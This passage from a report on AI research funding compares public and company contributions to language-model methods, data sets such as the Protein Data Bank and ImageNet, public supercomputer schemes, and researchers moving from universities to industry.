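Of the nine language-model papers, five came from universities and four from company laboratories, counting OpenAI as a company throughout. Four of the nine acknowledge public money, and the 2012 Toronto network would be a fifth if Hinton's long-running NSERC support counts. All three image papers acknowledge public money, bringing the total to seven of twelve, or eight with the Toronto network.

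This total depends on which parts are counted. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, made a more systematic list from a published survey of language models. Its *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023) records where each method came from and which large models use it. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) used the list to compare companies. Of the methods used in at least one of the ten largest publicly documented models, 26 had at least one company author. Google, excluding DeepMind, was responsible for 14 of these, OpenAI for five and Meta for three. Google's methods appeared 55 times across the ten models, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

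These figures understate the universities' contribution because Cottier and colleagues were comparing companies and left out methods whose authors all worked at universities, though the full data set includes them. That rule excludes Adam, the procedure that many developers use to adjust a network's parameters during training, and it would exclude all five university entries among the language-model parts in the table. The list also counts the Transformer paper three times, for the general design, for one version of it and for its way of marking word order. Cottier and colleagues call some of the choices "somewhat arbitrary".

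Methods credited to Google may also have received public money. One method in Google's column is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Two of its three authors worked only at the University of Toronto, and the third, Hinton, divided his time between Toronto and Google. They acknowledged funding from NSERC, from a Canadian public fund for research equipment, and from Google. Company money can also support university research. Two university researchers developed Adam, and one of them held a doctoral fellowship from Google.

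A fairer count would weight each part by how much it matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for training efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same quality. They trained small models with and without particular methods, compared Transformers with the older long short-term memory networks, and extrapolated the trends to the size of 2023's leading models.

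By one estimate, better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, DeepMind's correction to the scaling laws for 3.7, and everything else included in the estimate for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the Transformer 72% and the correction 16%. Both came from companies, so by this measure universities get very little of the credit for the language model.

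That conclusion gives the universities too little credit, though. The older networks in the experiment had no attention, so the Transformer's 72% includes whatever the Montreal idea contributed. It also includes the effect of residual connections, which came from Microsoft. Nobody has measured how much of the gain came from attention itself and how much from Google's decision to rely on it. The measure also leaves out FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of calculations, and human feedback, which makes a model more useful without making its training more efficient. A ranking by commercial value might well put human feedback near the top.

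The figure of 352 is itself extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. The estimated advantage grew from about 8 times at the easiest level of quality to 29 times at a harder one and 77 times at the computing levels of 2017. The overall estimate is also far below an earlier one of a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

Computing is the other large contribution. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing behind language models grew about ten-million-fold over roughly a decade, compared with the 22,000-fold gain from better methods. On the same logarithmic basis, computing would account for about 62% of the combined progress and methods for 38%. Companies paid for nearly all the computing in the largest models, so private money is the main source of progress by a wide margin when computing is counted.

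But this calculation treats computing and methods as separate contributions, and the experiments suggest that they interact. A Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the computing available, so Google's and OpenAI's spending made the idea more valuable, and the idea gave them better results for their money. There is therefore no clear way to divide the credit into percentages, though the percentages are still useful as evidence that neither computing nor methods did everything.

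The table is better evidence that public money was involved than that it was necessary. Several groups, including one at Google, were working on neural translation in 2014, so someone would probably have found attention before long. University groups might likewise have found the companies' methods later, if they could have afforded the experiments.

### The shift to company laboratories

Companies now build nearly all the largest models. In a 2023 *Science* article, presented in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies' share of the ten largest models, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that on 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with universities, held the top result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

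The later figures are much the same. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 87 came from companies, five from companies and universities together, one from a university and two from other organisations. Between 2014 and 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing, the leading universities, produced 26 each. Epoch AI chooses these models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, so the list is incomplete, but a less selective list would hardly reverse the gap between companies and universities.

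*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI papers posted online before formal publication and found that universities still wrote the most after ChatGPT's release. It also found that universities and companies wrote far fewer papers together than random pairing would produce. So the two groups now mostly work apart, unlike in the speech recognition papers of 2010 and 2011.

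Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging and checking the results. They point to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, part of which went to two DeepMind researchers for predicting the shapes of proteins, work that Chesterman and Loy describe as conceived and paid for inside a company. FlashAttention and direct preference optimisation are good evidence against giving up on the frontier. Both came from Stanford, in 2022 and 2023, when companies already built almost all the largest models, and researchers could show that both methods were useful without a giant model.

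Other ideas may be testable only with a giant model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with computing power can look unimpressive in a small experiment. A university group that tests such a method on the computers it can afford might reasonably drop it. If most future progress comes from such methods, the companies' greater computing power will also give them a lead in finding new ideas.

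### Public budgets and company spending

Companies were already spending far more on AI than governments in 2021. The American government, excluding the Pentagon, allocated $1.5 billion to AI that year, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Eastwood notes in *Study*, an article for MIT's management school, that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019 as the American government allocated in 2021.

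These sums do not measure the same thing. The $340 billion covers all company spending on AI, most of which was not for basic research. The American figure leaves out the Pentagon, whose Navy and Army offices appear repeatedly in the table. A comparison of research spending alone would show a smaller gap, but companies do not publish the figures needed to make it.

By 2025 the gap had widened. NSF said it was spending more than $700 million a year on AI. That October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it expected capital spending of $91 billion to $93 billion for the year, mainly on servers and data centres. At that rate it spent the equivalent of NSF's annual AI budget about every three days, and it planned to spend more in 2026. Much of that equipment runs search, advertising and cloud services for paying customers, so Alphabet's capital spending is not a research budget.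 But companies can train experimental models on the same kind of machines, and universities rarely have anything similar.

Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, largely because of the big cloud companies' data centres. Governments have responded on a far smaller scale. In August 2025 NSF promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The opinion article *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to coordinate researchers' access to shared computing, data and models.

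University researchers also get computing directly from companies. *FlashBoB* (2026), which continues the work on fast attention, acknowledges three NSF grants and an "invaluable" gift of GPU time from Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The Berkeley diffusion paper of 2020 had a similar arrangement with Google. In such projects, a grant may pay for the researchers while a company pays for the experiments. The research needs both, so it can't be classed simply as publicly funded or not.

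### Who funds AI papers

A dozen famous methods are a poor sample of a whole field, since people remember the successes. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, took a much broader sample of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used Scopus, a database of scientific publications, to extract the funders that each paper acknowledged. They sorted the papers into those that acknowledged a company, those that acknowledged only other funders such as governments and charities, and those that acknowledged no funder, and compared how often each group was cited. Their main results cover 2018 to 2022.

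About 51% of the papers acknowledged a public or non-profit funder, 10% acknowledged a company, and the remaining 40% or so named no funder. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies had begun publishing more of their work on their own websites. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme, which also supported the subword work at Edinburgh, was the single funder named most often in the wider set of papers that the study linked by citations.

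| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Papers with company funding received about twice as many citations as those with public or non-profit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas put the difference more strongly, reporting that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups. These percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the smallest group, the company-funded papers, and the median citation counts are a safer guide.

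The type of funding also explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers, under 2% of the variation. The study gives the share as 13.3% because it reports a correlation of 0.133 and does not square it. Companies may also choose to support researchers who are already prominent, so the higher citation counts do not prove that company money makes research better.

The study's other main claim, that company-funded research is unusually insular, is weaker still. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers 2% more than the average would predict, but by the study's own measure, papers with public or non-profit funding and papers with no funding cited their own group even more disproportionately. Company-funded papers cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years against 4.9 for public or non-profit funding and 5.0 for no funding, a difference of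 a few weeks to three months.

The group with no acknowledged funder is the largest problem for estimating public funding. Company researchers seldom acknowledge their employer, so a paper like Microsoft's on residual connections counts as unfunded. The group must therefore contain a good deal of company research, and the 10% understates what companies pay for. It also includes work by university researchers on ordinary salaries, which governments often pay. Each paper belongs to only one group, although many depend on several kinds of support, as attention did. The 51% includes charities as well as public funders, but it does show that support from sources other than companies was common across the field in the same years that companies took over building the largest models.

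## Data sets, software and computers built with public money

Publicly funded projects also produce data sets and software that companies can use directly, and governments let some companies use public supercomputers. A company that downloads a data set usually signs no contract with its makers and pays them nothing.

### Labelled words and pictures

Mitchell Marcus and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania started the Penn Treebank in 1989 so that programs could learn English grammar from examples. It is a collection of text in which each word has a label such as "past-tense verb" and many sentences have their structure marked. A program guessed the labels, and people corrected them. After a month's practice they checked more than 3,000 words an hour, so one pass through the 4.5 million words needed roughly 1,500 hours. Marking the sentence structure was much harder.

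In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus (1993) acknowledged grants from DARPA and the research offices of the Air Force and the Army, plus seed money from General Electric. He claimed no patents. About half the papers at a workshop on large text collections that summer had used the corpus, and researchers tested language models on it for many years afterward.

Companies have to pay to use the Penn Treebank commercially. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which DARPA helped to set up in 1992, distributes it and allows only for-profit members to use the consortium's data in products. Google also paid for a corrected version of the Wall Street Journal part, the consortium's *English News Text Treebank* (2015).

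WordNet is a dictionary arranged by meaning, and it is free to use for any purpose. George Miller, a psychologist at Princeton University, started it in 1985. It groups words that mean the same thing and links each group to broader and narrower ones, so a program can work out that a beagle is a dog and a dog is an animal. The Navy and the Army paid for much of the early work, with help from a charity, and NSF supported it later. IBM used WordNet in Watson, the program that beat two human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011.

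WordNet also supplied the categories for ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, wanted hundreds of pictures of every kind of object that WordNet named. Her team collected pictures from image search engines and paid about 49,000 people, through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each one showed. The collection grew to more than 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. The 2012 contest that the Toronto network won used part of it.

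Companies paid for some of ImageNet too. The 2009 paper that introduced it acknowledges an NSF grant held by Kai Li, a colleague of Fei-Fei Li, and research money from Google, Microsoft, Intel and Yahoo. Reviewers had turned down Fei-Fei Li's applications for federal grants, according to a 2017 account in the news site Quartz. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and teaching. Companies have benefited mainly from the networks that researchers trained on it, which developers can download and adapt to other tasks.

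MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, was built from samples gathered by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the agency that ran DARPA's speech tests. NIST collected the writing from Census Bureau staff and high-school students to test machines that might read forms. It used the staff's neat digits for training and the students' messier ones for testing, which made the results hard to interpret. LeCun and two colleagues mixed the samples and put 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing online. By 1998 LeCun's team had a commercial cheque reader that handled several million cheques a day, but it was trained on a much larger set of images. MNIST was useful to companies mostly as a common test.

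### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is the clearest case of public data that a company's AI system depended on. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs will bind to it. Scientists measure these shapes with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, which can take months or years, and have deposited their results in the archive since 1971. NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy fund its American branch. Most journals require authors to deposit a structure before publication, and anyone may use the data for any purpose.

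The archive's managers estimate that measuring a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so replacing the 200,000 structures the archive held in 2023 would cost about $20 billion. Governments in many countries, charities and drug companies all paid for the experiments, so the $20 billion cannot be credited entirely to public money, let alone to American public money. Running the American branch costs less than $10 million a year.

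DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these structures. The program takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and searches for related sequences from other species in databases that also rely heavily on public funding. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses such clues to predict where each atom sits, and during training it compares its prediction with the measured shape. DeepMind then had the trained network predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins and added the most confident predictions to the training examples. These predictions also depended on the archive, because the network that made them was trained on it.

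In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest supported by the National Institutes of Health in which teams predict protein structures that other scientists have measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was almost three. *Super Intelligence*, a National Science Foundation web page on the agency's AI funding, states that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, "facilitated" AlphaFold 2. That understates the archive's role, because the network could not have learned without measured structures.

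DeepMind may not have needed the whole archive. The OpenFold project, which rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as open software, found that the network came fairly close to its full accuracy after training on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set. At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost about $1 billion, which Google's parent company could have afforded. But nobody knew beforehand that 10,000 would be enough, or that the method would work at all. A company would have had to spend the $1 billion before finding out, and Nelson and Arrow expected firms to refuse that kind of bet.

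Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI that builds on AlphaFold. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it a combined $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if the projects succeed. In 2025 it raised $600 million from outside investors. Isomorphic does not owe the archive any payment because the archive's data can be used without conditions.

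The public did get something back. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the publicly funded European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, published free structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic developed together, was also trained on the archive, but academics can obtain the trained model only for non-commercial work. Companies can therefore use the archive freely and choose how much of the resulting work to share.

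### Brook, CUDA and vLLM

Graphics chips (GPUs) became practical for AI partly because of a project at Stanford. In the early 2000s, a programmer who wanted a GPU to do ordinary arithmetic had to write it as instructions for drawing a picture. Ian Buck, a doctoral student, and his colleagues removed this obstacle with Brook, an extension of the programming language C. The programmer wrote a rule for one item, such as adding a pair of numbers, and Brook applied it to a whole list in parallel. In their 2004 paper, Brook programs ran up to seven times as fast as the same calculations on an ordinary processor. The team thanked DARPA and the Department of Energy, as well as Nvidia, its rival ATI and other companies.

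Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped create CUDA, which the company released in 2007. CUDA lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for any kind of calculation, and it runs only on those chips, so developers who write for it have a reason to keep buying them.

ATI could also use Brook, because Stanford had published the code. AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, released its own version, called Brook+, but few programmers adopted it. Both rivals had access to the same publicly funded software, so the software alone cannot explain why Nvidia won. Nvidia also hired the person who knew most about Brook, redesigned its chips around general calculation, and kept paying for CUDA for years before AI made it profitable.

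The public money is harder to find behind vLLM, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that many companies use to run language models. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every earlier word to avoid recalculating them. Older programs reserved one continuous block of memory for the longest answer the model might give, and as little as a fifth of that memory held useful data. vLLM divides the memory into small blocks and assigns them as the answer grows, much as an ordinary computer shares memory among its programs. One chip can then serve two to four times as many requests.

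The 2023 paper on vLLM acknowledges gifts from eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, and from a university in Abu Dhabi. It names no American government agency. California's taxpayers help support Berkeley, where vLLM was developed, and federal grants paid for earlier Berkeley software such as Apache Spark, on which the company Databricks was founded. But judging by the paper's acknowledgements, vLLM is mainly a case of companies paying a public university to write software they all use.

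### Who may use public supercomputers

Governments measure the supercomputer time they give away in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The European Union and Britain offer this time directly to start-ups, while the American programme is mainly for researchers.

| Programme | Can start-ups use it? | GPU hours per project | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories, Fast Lane | Yes, free | Up to 50,000 | 3 months |
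| UK Gateway | Yes, free | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| UK Rapid Access | Yes, free for small and medium firms | 20,000 | 3 months |
| UK open access call | Small and medium firms may apply | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| UK Sovereign AI | A few selected firms | Up to 1 million | Not stated |
| US NAIRR pilot | Only with a federal grant | Varies | 12 months |

The EU runs its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which it shares with national governments. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 centres that combine supercomputers with technical help. According to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a guide from the LUMI supercomputer, small AI firms pay nothing and other industrial users can pay for what they use. EuroHPC JU (2025) reserved up to 30% of the EU's share of machine time for industrial users. In *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*,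 EuroHPC JU promises a decision within four working days.

The conditions are light. In its *FAQs*, EuroHPC JU asks users to acknowledge the machines in related publications, help with publicity events and submit a report. The EU does not ask for shares or royalties. Firms in Britain, Israel and Türkiye can also apply to use the older machines, so some of the benefit goes to companies outside the EU.

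Britain's two main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. In *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI, the country's main public research funder, promises small firms access within two weeks. It also runs a smaller scheme for beginners from any sector and has invited bids for larger projects.

British subsidy rules limit the share of a small firm's project costs that free computing can cover. For experimental development, the limit is 45% of eligible costs, according to UKRI. At an invented price of £2 an hour, 20,000 GPU hours would be worth £40,000. The project's eligible costs must then be at least £89,000, so the firm has to find about £49,000 elsewhere. This reduces the risk of crowding out private spending, though a firm that had planned to spend the £89,000 anyway would still save £40,000.

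The largest British allocations come with a possible return for the state. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced in April 2026 that its Sovereign AI unit had given computing time to six start-ups, several of which granted the unit a right of first refusal on future investments in exchange. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reported that one of the six, Cosine, which makes coding models, received 500,000 GPU hours and gave the unit an option to join its next funding round. The state would still have to pay for any shares it bought under these rights.

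Start-ups' demand for public computing far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU hours. All of Isambard-AI's chips, running nonstop for a year, would supply about 48 million. In June, Sovereign AI doubled the computing available to start-ups. By September it had closed the application round, according to its *Offer Beyond Investment*.

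In the United States, NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, the pilot was open to American researchers and teachers, and to start-ups and small businesses only if they held federal grants. Companies supply much of the computing, and the partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. UIDP, a group that promotes partnerships between universities and industry, put NSF's investment at $30 million and companies' in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. In this programme, therefore, private firms are subsidising public research.

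The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making the programme permanent (Government Executive, 2026). When NSF announced the programme's new operations centre in September, it said the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with a partner in Texas. Its award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The money pays for coordination, a single website and user support. It amounts to $7 million a year, which would not buy a machine that could compete with a large company's.

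Companies can also benefit from public computers they never use. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used Isambard-AI to train a model with 7.24 billion parameters on texts from 1700 to 1913, then released the model and data online. They had only 54 billion words and pieces of words, nearly 98% of them from books in the library of Harvard, a private university. British Library books and the record of debates in the British parliament supplied about 2%.

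### What companies obtained without governments

Modern language models need far more text than that, and much of it comes from Common Crawl, a private non-profit that has copied large parts of the web since 2007. Its founder, the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz, paid for nearly all of it for 15 years. A filtered version made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Common Crawl charges nothing, so companies that train on its text benefit from private charity. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023.

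Companies also produce data they do not share. By 2017 Google had an internal collection of 300 million labelled pictures, more than 20 times the size of ImageNet. AI developers hold records of their users' conversations and pay people to write and compare answers. No public archive has similar data on that scale.

The gap in computing is even larger. Isambard-AI's chips make up about 0.03% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stanford HAI's count. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on Google's own chips. Some start-ups may still be unable to run their first experiments without free public computing.

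### Putting a price on free inputs

Economists usually value an input by its price, but the Protein Data Bank is free to use. Its value to DeepMind depends on what DeepMind would have done without it, not on the archive's replacement cost or running cost. The OpenFold result suggests that a much smaller collection might have been enough. Many users share the archive without using it up, so there is no obvious way to divide its cost among them. Charging a fee would produce a price but, as Arrow argued, it would also keep some users away.

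Computing time is easier to price than a data set, because a GPU hour that one firm uses is not available to another and commercial suppliers sell the same thing. British officials can therefore check free computing against a subsidy limit, but no such check applies when a company downloads a data set.

National accounts generally value free government services at what they cost to provide, so they record the Protein Data Bank's budget but miss most of its value to companies. Company accounts leave it out. Alphabet's research spending includes the salaries and computers behind AlphaFold but nothing for the 170,000 protein structures used to train it, which makes the project look almost wholly private.

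Citations are an incomplete record of this public support, because authors tend to cite papers and often leave out the data and software they used. A patent on a drug designed by Isomorphic may well cite the AlphaFold paper, which came from a company, without citing any of the thousands of experiments that supplied AlphaFold's training data.

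## Researchers trained on public money and hired by firms

Companies also obtain publicly funded knowledge by hiring the people who have it, and no patent or contract records the transfer. Professors use research grants partly to pay doctoral students and research staff. Doing the research teaches the students a good deal that never gets into a paper, such as which experiments failed and how to tell that a training run has gone wrong.

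In 2013 Google bought a start-up that came out of Hinton's laboratory in Toronto. Hinton, whose research NSERC had long supported, moved to Google with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, his co-authors on the 2012 image network paper.

Grants train many people besides well-known researchers. Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg (2024), in *How to Track the Economic Impact of Public Investments in AI*, started from 3,143 NSF grant holders who had presented work at major AI conferences. Spending records linked them to more than 46,000 other people, including about 30,000 students and trainees. Many of the 46,000 may never publish a paper or file a patent, so measuring the effects of public money only through papers and patents will miss them.

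### How many AI researchers work in industry

The most detailed evidence on where AI researchers work comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021, counting as an AI researcher anyone who had published more in AI and neighbouring topics than in any other field. They took names and employers from a large database of academic papers, searched for people with those names living within 50 miles of the employer, and used confidential payroll records to find which of them had worked there within two years of the paper. They matched 63% of the author entries.

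Earlier studies had mostly followed researchers through the addresses on their papers, but many researchers who join companies stop publishing and disappear from the data. Payroll records still include them.

| | 2001 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% | 68% |
| AI papers from industry | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents from industry | 86% | 95% |
| Pay of the top 1% in industry (2015 dollars) | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
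| Pay of the top 1% at universities (2015 dollars) | $301,000 | $392,000 |

"Industry" here covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals. A person counts as a researcher from their first paper onwards, so the 68% presumably includes programmers who wrote one AI paper as students and nothing since. This may partly explain why industry had about two thirds of the researchers but produced only a third of the papers.

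Among AI researchers, the gap in pay between the top 1% in industry and the top 1% at universities grew by 400%, from about $294,000 a year to $1.5 million. For scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%. The industry figures leave out stock options that employees have not yet used, so the true gap is probably larger. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, but this is weaker evidence of a problem because, as the field grew, universities took on more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

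The share of university researchers moving to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later. But many doctoral students are on a university's payroll, so those who graduate and join a company are counted along with professors who resign to do so. Since young people account for most of the increase, much of it probably consists of graduates who would have left at that point anyway.

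After 2017, moves by researchers under 40 to large, old firms (at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business) rose from 2.6% a year to 3.8%, while moves to all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the Transformer, which favoured companies that already had a lot of data and computing power. Part of the rise may instead come from how firms are classified. Google was founded in 1998, so if the records use that date, it joined the "old" group in 2018, and its hires changed category just as the figures jumped. In that case, moves to younger firms also grew somewhat, though the flat 2.6% doesn't show it.

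### What researchers publish after they move

Akcigit and colleagues studied how a move to industry changes a researcher's work by comparing academics who joined industry with academics who changed universities, so everyone in the comparison had been willing to move. They matched people by field, age and year, and looked at the three years before and after each move made between 2004 and 2018. The two groups had been on similar paths before they moved.

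Three years after the move, researchers who had moved to industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, or about a third. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a small base, and their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

If Arrow was right that knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it, the fall in papers is a loss and reduces the spillover from the public money that trained these researchers. But the measure leaves out software that companies give away, such as Meta's PyTorch. The comparison also can't rule out that people who join companies had already decided to publish less, although the similar paths beforehand make this less likely. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and companies have since become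 more secretive about their leading models.

AI researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than those who moved between universities, compared with a 23% premium for scientists in general. So the researchers received much of the benefit of their training, and the public's most direct share was the income tax on their pay.

Many of the 42,000 must have trained on public grants, but the study doesn't record who paid for their education, so it can't show how many did or which governments paid. This seriously limits its use for judging what AI companies owe to public funding. About 55% of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born outside the United States, including 19% in China and 10% in India. Some of them will have had a first degree funded by one country and a doctorate funded by another.

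### Earlier studies of who leaves

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used the older method of identifying researchers' employers from their published papers. They followed 60,701 researchers and found that about 8% had moved from universities to industry. Researchers were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) or if their papers were cited more often. Those who moved were at first cited more than similar researchers who stayed, but this advantage faded.

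The 8% is far below what the payroll data would suggest. The method explains much of the difference, because it misses graduates who join a company and never publish again. The finding on citations has a similar weakness. A company can leave its best results unpublished, so a fall in citations to a researcher's published papers may mean that the best work is no longer in them.

A later study by Jurowetzki, Hain and other colleagues, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia for industry and that their papers became less novel afterwards. Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite this work in their Nature article, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, reporting that a top-cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to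 move to industry in the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations.

That figure compares two extremes, and it is high largely because the average veteran so rarely leaves. Even if the young star had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, three times the rate for everyone under 40, the veteran's chance would be only 0.2%. The figure is good evidence that companies hire some of the best young people, but it does not mean that universities are emptying.

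In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) studied professors, whose departure matters more for teaching. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 211 who had left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon, which DARPA had supported for decades, lost 16 tenured professors.

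Gofman and Jin then asked whether the students left behind founded fewer companies. For each of 84 universities, they compared the share of AI professors who left in a given period with the number of students who later founded AI start-ups, accounting for lasting differences between universities and for trends that affected all of them. Where the departure rate for tenured professors was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the rates typically vary), nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI start-ups. Those who did raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million.

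The loss of founders is small in absolute terms. The average university in the sample produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% loss is about one founder every 30 years. At Stanford, which had 125 founders in nine years, it would be about six over those nine years.

Only departures four to six years before graduation had an effect. Departures in the last three years before graduation had none, nor did departures of untenured staff. Gofman and Jin take this to mean that students who arrived after a professor had left never learned what that professor knew, while students who had already started learned at least some of it. This seems plausible, but they tried nine versions of the departure rate, which makes it more likely that one would show an effect by chance.

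Gofman and Jin tested other explanations. Trouble in the local economy is an unlikely cause, because 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. A general decline at the university is also unlikely, since other software start-ups by its graduates did not suffer. The list of departures is incomplete, however. At four universities they checked, their LinkedIn sample covered an average of 71% of the AI professors. They also counted 70 professors who kept a university post while working for a company and may well have continued teaching.

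The study also measures only the students' losses. The 62 companies that professors founded, and the work the other 149 professors did for their new employers, could have been worth more than the student start-ups that were never founded. The study is therefore evidence of what a university's students lose when professors leave, but it doesn't settle whether the economy as a whole gained or lost.

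### Following people through payroll records

None of these studies starts from a grant and follows the people it paid. Lane and colleagues propose to do this, partly because official statistics capture AI activity poorly. For example, when Texas officials used a new industry code for AI in February 2024, they found only 298 firms in the state, with 1,021 workers.

The researchers start with UMETRICS, a collection of university accounts held at the University of Michigan. It lists the people whom each federal grant paid, and it covers about 41% of the federal government's research spending at universities. They pick out grant holders who have spoken at major AI conferences, then find everyone else on those grants, including students who never published. They then look for these people in the wage records that employers send to state governments for unemployment insurance, which show each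 person's employer and pay.

If the links work, the method connects a named grant to a job at a named company, which fills a gap left by other studies. It also finds people in industries not usually thought of as AI. Lane and colleagues suggest that the extra pay of people with AI experience could count as a return on the research investment. That would overstate the return, since talented people would have earned more than average even without the grant.

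The first estimates depended heavily on how the researchers defined a worker "touched" by AI. IRIS's *Industries of Ideas Project Slides* (2024), from the Michigan institute that runs UMETRICS, gave a narrow estimate of 411,000 American workers and a broad one of 36 million. The broad estimate included industries with more than one company author of AI papers per 10,000 employees. Nearly all of the 36 million may therefore never have worked on AI, so the number is of little use for measuring what public research achieved. The broad estimate also came from public workforce data, not the linked records.

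The linked records came from a three-year pilot in Ohio, for which NSF paid $4.5 million. IRIS (2024) announced the first measures of jobs and employers that November. Among the industries shown in IRIS's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas*, the largest flow of people from AI grants between 2010 and 2024 was from engineering research to manufacturing. Another large flow was from fundamental research to professional and technical firms, and flows to the information sector were smaller. This is useful evidence that training on AI grants benefits ordinary firms as well as AI companies. But Ohio has a lot of manufacturing, and its wage records do not include graduates who leave for jobs in states such as California.

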